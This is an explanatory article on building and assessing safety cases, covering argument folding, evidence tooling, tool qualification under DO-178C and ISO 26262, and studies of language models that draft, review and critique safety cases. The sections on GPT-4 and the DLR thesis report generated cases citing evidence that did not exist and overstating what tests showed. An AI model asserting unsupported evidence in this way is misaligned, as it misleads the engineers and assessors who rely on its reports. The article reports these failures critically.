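### Folding an argument to make it readable

Generated arguments can be too large to read comfortably. In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney and colleagues let an engineer fold part of a diagram into a single node. A folded goal hides the reasoning beneath a claim, a folded strategy combines several steps into one, and a folded evidence node replaces a completed branch. Their example is an argument that a ground-based radar system keeps an unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. A manager could see one node for the operating procedures and another for the equipment, and open either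 for details.

They also proved mathematically that folding doesn't change the argument, so unfolding every node restores the original diagram. A folded node counts as unfinished if anything inside it is unfinished, so an author can't hide a gap by folding the node that contains it. But folding does hide any assumptions attached to the nodes inside. Denney and colleagues believe that folding makes a safety case easier to read, though they don't present this as a measured result. They say that someone must still review the whole case, so folding can shorten a manager's briefing but doesn't reduce what the assessor has to read.

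### Evidence in separate tools and in prose

All of these methods need input in a form that software can process. Real projects keep their evidence in many separate tools, and someone has to write code to connect them. Each program on the Evidential Tool Bus needs its own wrapper, and AdvoCATE's developers have to code each connection to a verification tool. AdvoCATE's queries search the argument but not the documents linked to it.

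Prose is even harder for conventional tools to handle. Suppose a test report for the brake controller has "pass" in its summary table and a note on page 9 explaining that the engineer repeated two tests after replacing a cable. Software can easily import the "pass", but judging whether the cable matters requires knowing why it failed and whether production cars use the same type.

In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software), a programme to automate the evaluation of software evidence so that certifiers could decide quickly whether a system's risk is acceptable. Different teams worked on generating evidence, organising it, and building arguments from it. General Electric's research laboratory led work on RACK, a shared database that stores requirements, tests and analyses in a common format. Sorokin and colleagues cite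 another of the projects, DesCert, which builds software together with the evidence needed to certify it. ARCOS has mainly published tools and demonstrations, not measurements of how much time certifiers save.

A common format works best when a project adopts it from the beginning. A manufacturer that reuses a ten-year-old component would have to convert the old records, and the people who understood them may have left. Suppliers may also refuse to put detailed test results into a database that their customers can search.

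### Judgement and signatures

To link evidence to a claim, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Denney and colleagues give an example from Swift, the claim that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the air meets the wing. The claim rests on wind-tunnel measurements of an air-speed probe, the design team's review of the formula, a proof about the code, and a failure rate from the probe's data sheet. Software can attach all four items to the claim, but an engineer has to decide whether a probe calibrated in a wind tunnel will behave the same way on the aircraft, and whether four items are enough.

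The team also tried to calculate confidence in this claim. The model needed a starting value for each item, and they chose 0.9 for both the calibration and the proof. They gave the proof and the formula review equal weight, and acknowledged that choosing such weights needed more research. The calculation was automatic, but it relied on values and weights that people had chosen.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. Britain's offshore regulations require the operator to prepare the safety case, and under ISO 26262 a manager decides whether to release the product. A company can buy software to help with these duties, but it can't transfer them to the software. Denney and colleagues argue that because people ultimately sign off software, analysis tools have to show how they reach their results and not act as "black boxes".

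Generation can therefore shift work from the author to the reviewer. At two minutes per node, reading a 2,000-node argument takes about 67 hours. Someone who wrote the argument would already know much of it, but the person who signs a generated one may be seeing it for the first time, and readers tend to lose attention over a long series of similar branches.

### Tool qualification

An engineer who relies on a tool's output without checking it needs a reason to trust the tool. DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Its companion document, DO-330, sets out the qualification work. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool's level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software level.

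| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that writes flight code belongs in the first row. A tool like AutoCert would belong in the third row if it only replaced a manual code review, and in the second if the developer also used its proofs to justify dropping some tests. The table doesn't cover a tool that only draws the argument, because DO-178C doesn't require an argument.

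Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers the same problem. The developer assesses whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or miss one, and how likely someone is to notice. The tool needs qualification unless a fault couldn't affect safety or someone would very probably catch it. For the least trusted tools at ASIL D, the standard most highly recommends validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard.

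Suppose a program builds the brake controller's argument from a database of test results. If an engineer opens every report to confirm that it supports its claim, the engineer will probably notice a wrong link, and the program needs no qualification. But the program has then saved only the drawing and typing, not the reading. To skip the reading too, the company has to qualify the program for that use and reconsider the qualification when it installs a new version. Even then, qualification can show only that the program copies links correctly from the database, not that an engineer was right to enter them.

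The tool's developers can reduce this burden by proving some of its operations correct. Denney and colleagues did this for folding because they think tools for critical systems deserve assurance similar to that of the systems themselves. Proof suits an operation with an exact definition, such as folding a diagram, but a developer can't prove that a program correctly judges whether evidence is sufficient, because nobody has written an exact definition of "sufficient".

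### Small examples and unproven benefits

Researchers rarely get to try their tools on a complete industrial safety case, because companies keep their safety cases confidential. Denney and colleagues chose the Swift aircraft mainly because it and its developers were at their own research centre. The Vanderbilt team used a remote-controlled car, and Sorokin and colleagues used a parking system from a research project they belonged to. These examples can show that a method works, but not how it would handle 10,000 artefacts, some of them in scanned documents, from four companies that use different names for the same component.

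Small examples also make it easy to leave out the time-consuming preparation. A table with 14 entries takes an afternoon to fill in, so a paper can start with the table already filled in. For a whole car, filling in and maintaining the table could be most of the work.

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York criticise safety case research for lacking proof of benefit, and their criticism applies to most of the tools described here. Denney and Pai hypothesised that automation reduces time, effort and badly formed arguments, but were still planning an evaluation when they wrote. The timing experiment in *ACCESS* is inconclusive because only one person used each method.

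Researchers may also be working on a problem that practitioners don't consider the most urgent. Few of the companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed complained about how long writing takes, and de la Vara and colleagues' respondents asked for better information more often than for better tools. But people who have never used a good generator may not think to ask for one, so these opinions are an imperfect guide. Building a generator is a more natural research project than persuading a design team to keep its trace links up to date.

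### Writing as part of the safety work

Some of the manual work may be worth keeping. Lord Cullen held that a safety case is mainly for the company's own assurance. If so, the engineers have to do the thinking, and a document produced without that thinking fails in its main purpose even if every sentence is true. The CERN team found gaps in the public documents by writing its argument by hand. An engineer who has to explain why an 8% sensor difference is safe may discover the rule about 3% pedal travel, but someone who approves a generated paragraph probably won't.

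This argument is strongest for deciding what to claim, how to break the claim down and what could be wrong with it. Patterns are risky here because an engineer can fill in every blank without asking whether the pattern suits the system. But writing by hand doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood the hazards either, as the Nimrod case shows.

The argument is much weaker for clerical work. Updating the version number in 400 references teaches an engineer nothing about brakes and takes time away from looking for hazards. Automation can even prompt some of the thinking. Before AutoCert could support the claim about Swift's ailerons, the team had to state all 20 assumptions behind the proof. An engineer writing the same argument in prose could easily have left most of them out, and reviewers could not then have questioned them.

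## Can language models write safety cases?

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can turn a description of a system into a well-formed safety argument. Researchers have been testing the quality of these arguments since 2023, mostly on small examples and with models that are now several generations old. The models draft well, but most published scores measure how an argument reads, how closely it resembles another argument or how often it cites a document, and an argument for a dangerous system could score well on all of these.

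### How the experiments work

The researcher writes a prompt that describes the system. The prompt may also include the hazards, the rules of GSN, a worked example from another system, or an argument pattern to fill in. The model usually returns structured prose, in which each line is a node with a label such as G2 or Sn1, and indentation shows which node supports which. Some researchers ask for a stricter format, such as XML, that a program can convert into a diagram.

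Scoring is harder, because a safety argument has no single right answer. If engineers have already published a case for the same system, the researcher can ask people to rate how closely the generated case matches it. A program can also calculate the cosine similarity of the two texts by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measuring the angle between the lists. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way. Without a reference case, experts rate whether the claims are reasonable, or the researcher counts something simpler, such as how many items of evidence cite a document.

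A model given the brake controller's description, its hazard and the causes might well write something close to the ten nodes in the first section. But it could also write "fault-injection test report" in Sn1 even if no one had done the test.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Sivakumar and colleagues began by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 19 questions about GSN. Two graduate students marked the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate), and the average was 1.44. One mistake was the shape GPT-4 gave for assumption and justification nodes.

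GPT-4 then wrote safety cases for two systems that already had published ones. One was an X-ray machine like those that scan people at airports, and its published case has nine nodes. The other was software that uses tyre noise to detect whether a road is dry, and its published case has 14 nodes. The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt for each system and ran each version four times, producing 32 cases. Three people rated how closely these matched the published cases, from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

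| Prompt included | Tyre noise: raters | Tyre noise: cosine | X-ray: raters | X-ray: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.867 |
| Details of the system | 2.8 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.902 |
| GSN rules and an example | 3.25 | 0.897 | 3.5 | 0.817 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.895 | 3.5 | 0.895 |

For the tyre software, including details of the system in the prompt improved the raters' scores more than including the rules of GSN did. The cosine scores hardly changed, and the prompt that the raters scored worst had the highest one. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that cosine similarity doesn't directly assess structure. Yet their estimate that GPT-4's cases were at best 80–90% correct is much closer to the cosine scores than to the raters' "moderately correct".

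The raters judged the reasonableness of the generated nodes more favourably, with averages of 2.7 for the tyre software and 2.3 for the X-ray machine. In one run GPT-4 added a branch about compliance with safety standards, which the published X-ray case lacks, and supported it with "compliance certification documents" and training records. The researchers count these as valid additions. But the prompt for that run contained no details of the machine, so GPT-4 had no evidence that any such documents existed.

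### Filling patterns and training on generated examples

Odu and colleagues later gave the models more structure by rewriting argument patterns as formal rules, so that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could fill in the blanks, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). They turned this method into an online tool called SmartGSN and applied it to Baidu Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The safety case covers the component that predicts where other road users will go, and has 38 nodes. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that Odu and colleagues found their models' output "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify critical systems without human involvement.

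A language model can take the hazards and tests from ordinary prose, so an engineer doesn't have to put them in a table first, as they would for a conventional pattern filler. But when information is missing, a language model tends to fill the gap with a plausible sentence, whereas NASA's AdvoCATE left a visible placeholder.

In a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) adapted Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to write safety cases. For the training material, ChatGPT listed 1,000 safety-critical systems, and a much larger Llama model wrote a safety analysis and a safety case for each one.

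The test system was U-Shift, DLR's driverless vehicle, which carries interchangeable capsules. Because the small model could handle only a limited length of text, Zambou Zambou divided the vehicle into subsystems by hand and tested three: boarding, control and communication. ChatGPT wrote the safety analysis for each, using a DLR document about the whole vehicle. Five checks on each generated case covered the top claim, the context, the subsystems, the hazards and the relevant standards. Of the 15 checks, 12 passed, one passed partly and two failed. The partial pass and both failures concerned missing references to standards.

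The hazard check for the communication system was lenient. The analysis lists five hazards: loss of the network, delayed data, unauthorised access, corrupted data and incomplete messages to passengers. The generated case has only three goals in their place, but it still passed. One of those goals is a claim that simulation and formal analysis have validated the algorithms of the operator's interface, with no mention of any of the five hazards. The subsystem check also passed, although the argument omits one of the four parts, the one that monitors the connection.

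Some of the evidence was invented. The argument cites "formal analysis reports" and has a context node stating that they are available, but the safety analysis lists unit, integration, stress, simulation and field tests and no formal analysis. The argument also ignores a possible problem in the safety analysis. Critical commands from the operator must arrive within 100 milliseconds, but data took less than 100 milliseconds in only 95% of the tests. An engineer would ask about the other 5%, but the generated argument claims that the evidence holds "under all operational conditions".

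The case for the control system has a different weakness. One claim is that the vehicle copes with losing its command interface. The evidence node for this claim contains "Implementation of command interface recovery algorithms", which is a design feature, not a result. An attached assumption is that the module is designed to recover from such losses, so the argument assumes much of what it has to show.

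These mistakes came from a small model in a student project, and a current model would probably avoid many of them. How they passed the checks is more worrying, because the checks looked for nodes of the right kind, which generated text nearly always has.

### Agents that search a company's documents

The most advanced of these experiments uses an agent, a model that works in a loop and chooses each step based on the results of the last. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) applied it to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to show that their digital products are secure. The cases are about security, but finding documents and linking them to claims is the same work as for safety.

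The product was PATROLIoT, a system of sensors and cameras that detects wildfires, made by a small company called Catalink. The law lets the company assess this product itself, so its own staff would have to find the evidence among design documents, test reports and internal records. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It receives one legal requirement and a product description of less than 1,800 characters.
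2. It searches the company's documents, which a program has already split into passages.
3. It reads the results, rewrites its query and searches again until it has enough.
4. It returns a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with a link to the source of each item of evidence where it has one.

The researchers ran a medium-sized model on their own computers so that no confidential document left the project. It wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86%) contained a reference to a document. The other 49 are also useful because they show where the company may lack documentation or the search may have failed.

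Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. For the brake controller, a link from Sn1 to the test report for last year's software would count as a success.

The researchers also trained a second, smaller model to judge whether an item of evidence supports a claim, using pairs from the generated cases. On records from an independent auditor, it judged 21 of 24 pairs correctly (88%), but that is a small test. The researchers typically made the wrong pairs by matching evidence with an unrelated claim. Recognising that a battery report doesn't support a claim about passwords is much easier than noticing that tests with one faulty sensor don't support a claim about any sensor fault. Catalink's product owner, a co-author, checked a sample of predictions from the same version of the model and judged only 42% technically correct.

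*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for medical devices. Each generated statement becomes a record that also contains its sources and their versions, its assumptions, any signs of weak support, and the reviewer's decision with a reason.

In their example, a manufacturer changes how an infusion pump detects a blocked tube. The software retrieves the requirement for the alarm's timing, the old failure analysis, the test of the alarm's delay and a complaint about a late response. The model then proposes that a delayed alarm could leave a patient with too little of the drug. The reviewer sees that the hazard is already recorded but the change adds a new way for it to happen, and merges the two entries. A system like this could reduce much of the searching in change impact analysis. The researchers plan to compare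 it with simpler uses of a model on unpublished devices and to measure how much time experts spend on review, but have not yet run that comparison.

None of these studies reports that a regulator or an independent assessor has accepted a safety case drafted by a model.

### What likeness to a reference case leaves out

Suppose a researcher uses the brake controller's safety case as the reference, and its writers overlooked water in the connector. A model that reproduces the case exactly repeats the omission but gets the best possible score, while one that adds a claim about water scores worse because its output resembles the reference less. Sivakumar and colleagues' separate rating for reasonable additions helps, but the raters still have to recognise the addition as valuable, and they can't give credit for a hazard that neither the model nor the reference mentions.

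Published safety cases may also be poor tests, because a model could have seen them, or papers describing them, during training. Yu and colleagues included the recent Baidu Apollo case partly to reduce this risk, but accept that some remains. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing only on unpublished or newly written cases.

The examples are also small. Sivakumar and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used cases with between nine and 76 nodes, while the Large Hadron Collider's has 506. Some of the hardest problems, such as branches that use different words for the same signal, appear only at the larger size. Current models can handle far longer texts than those of 2023, so researchers could now test them on a case that large.

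Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. When a person writes a poor argument, it often contains vague claims, inconsistent terminology or unfinished sections that warn the reader. A model writes equally smoothly whether or not it has evidence about a hazard. People also miss hazards when they write by hand, so a fair test would compare the two methods. Researchers could take a system whose hazards they know but haven't published, have some teams write its safety case by hand and others with a model, then count the hazards each team missed and the hours it spent. None of the studies described here did this.

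Better models will help with hazards that someone could infer from the documents. If the description mentions an unsealed connector beneath the car, a good model may well identify water as a hazard, but someone has to look at the car to find a connector that the description leaves out.

### Models as reviewers

A model can also criticise a safety case that people have written. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases. The models followed the four review passes from the GSN standard, which range from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it. With three styles of prompt and five runs of each combination, they wrote 960 reviews.

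Each model also graded the cases from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average grades were similar, mostly around 3, but they disagreed about which cases were worse. On Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, nine of the 12 results for individual grades were below zero and the highest was 0.15. A company that used such a grade to decide whether a case was ready could get a different answer by switching models.

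One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews. Reviews from prompts that set out the steps were usually informative, but less often useful. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. With a prompt that gave both the steps and an example, its usefulness scores were 1.9 for finding structural errors and 3.0 for challenging the argument, where 1 is best. Reviewers most need help challenging the argument, because conventional software already finds structural errors.

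The models were unreliable even at finding duplicate labels and unsupported goals. All four sometimes missed them, whereas a short script would find every one. One published case, for an infusion pump, uses the label G3 for two different goals. The goal about giving too much of the drug has nothing beneath it, while the goal about giving too little has supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported goal, but Gemini reported both as unsupported.

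The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't supplied. Someone familiar with the system would know that the documents were sound, and would waste time reading these objections. An agent with access to the files could avoid that problem. It would be sensible to have a script check the structure, a model question the content, and an engineer who knows the system decide which questions matter.

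### Models that search for defeaters

A language model is better suited to looking for defeaters than to writing the argument, because its mistakes do less harm. A reviewer can dismiss a silly doubt in a minute, and if the model misses a real one, the case is no worse than before, as long as the engineers keep looking themselves.

Viger and colleagues had a model generate doubts, known as defeaters, about the Large Hadron Collider case and about a 317-node case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Two safety experts gave each of the 171 defeaters a score of 0, 1 or 2 for stating what the problem is, where it applies and why it matters. Rohlinger and colleagues later reanalysed the defeaters.

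One doubt about the collider was that the argument relies completely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. It scored 2 for both "what" and "where", but 1 for "why" because its only reason was that the monitors might fail. Another doubt was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system. It scored 2 for "why", but 0 for "where" because it didn't identify a claim.

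Most of the suggestions looked sensible. For the cruise control, one expert gave full marks for the reason in 55 of 75 cases and the other in 50. But they gave the same score in only 42 cases, or 56%, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance given how often each used each score. Across both systems, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, so the experts weren't necessarily careless, but a team might still act on different doubts depending on who reviewed the list.

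Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many it misses, was 0.84. They trained it on the defeaters on which the two experts agreed, so it learned from the clearer cases. It can recognise a specific, well-explained doubt but can't tell whether the doubt is true of the machine.

The scores also don't count doubts that the model never raised. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that studies relying mainly on prompts had recurring problems, including duplicates, weak safety measures and missed rare hazards, which are the ones engineers most need help with. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Graydon finds that "defeaters" have been redefined as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in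 the reasoning. A general search for doubts may therefore be no substitute for a proper safety analysis.

Someone also has to keep track of what happened to each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for this, based on 46 papers about how engineers document doubts. In one example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The card would record who or what raised the doubt, which version of the drone it applies to, why it matters, and how the team resolved it or why they dismissed it.

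Recording whether a person or a program raised each doubt helps an auditor judge how thorough the search was, but it takes work. The researchers list 16 criteria for good documentation, so a team that met them all for 171 generated doubts would fill in 2,736 entries. They have tried the cards on two systems and leave user studies for later.

### Drafting evidence and proving code

Of the 90 papers in Gangopadhyay and colleagues' review, 29 concern failure modes and effects analysis, and only 14 concern assurance cases or defeaters. Researchers therefore use models more often to draft one kind of evidence than to write the argument. A failure mode missing from that evidence will also be missing from the safety case, however good the argument is. Models can also write test plans, but someone still has to connect the brake controller to a rig and measure the pressure.

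Mathematical proof is different, because a computer can check the result. For example, a computer could check a language model's formal proof that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Writing machine-checked proofs can take people years, and proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. Readers don't have to trust a language model to trust its proof, because the proof-checking software rejects wrong steps. A company that wanted to use such proofs in place of other verification would have to justify its trust in that software, but probably not in the language model. No comparable program can check that a GSN argument is sound.

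DO-178C's supplement on formal methods lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with proofs. A proof that code has no memory errors mainly helps meet one of the 71 objectives at Level A, which requires the source code to be accurate and consistent. That objective also covers timing, arithmetic errors and interference between tasks, and a proof about single-threaded programs can't cover the last of these. Proofs that the code meets its low-level requirements would replace much more, including many of the tests behind MC/DC coverage. The developer would then need another way to show that the requirements are complete and that all the code has a purpose. Some tests on the actual aircraft computer would remain, because the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as described.

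For verifying small units of software, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D but highly recommends requirements-based tests at every ASIL. A car maker could argue for replacing some of those tests with proofs, but would have to write the rationale. When software of different ASILs shares a computer, ISO 26262 also requires a claim that a fault in the less critical part can't disturb the more critical part. Proofs about memory could help support that claim. A library that never writes outside its own memory can't overwrite the braking software's data, although it could still take up too much of the processor's time.

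A company that reuses a library with such a proof would need to use the exact version the proof covers and keep inputs within the size limits. It would still need requirements for what the library does in its product.

The proof is also useful only if someone chose the right property to prove. When the engineers raised the brake controller's sensor limit from 5% to 8%, a model could have proved that the code discards any pair of readings more than 8% apart. The proof would have been correct, but the car would still have braked lightly by itself.
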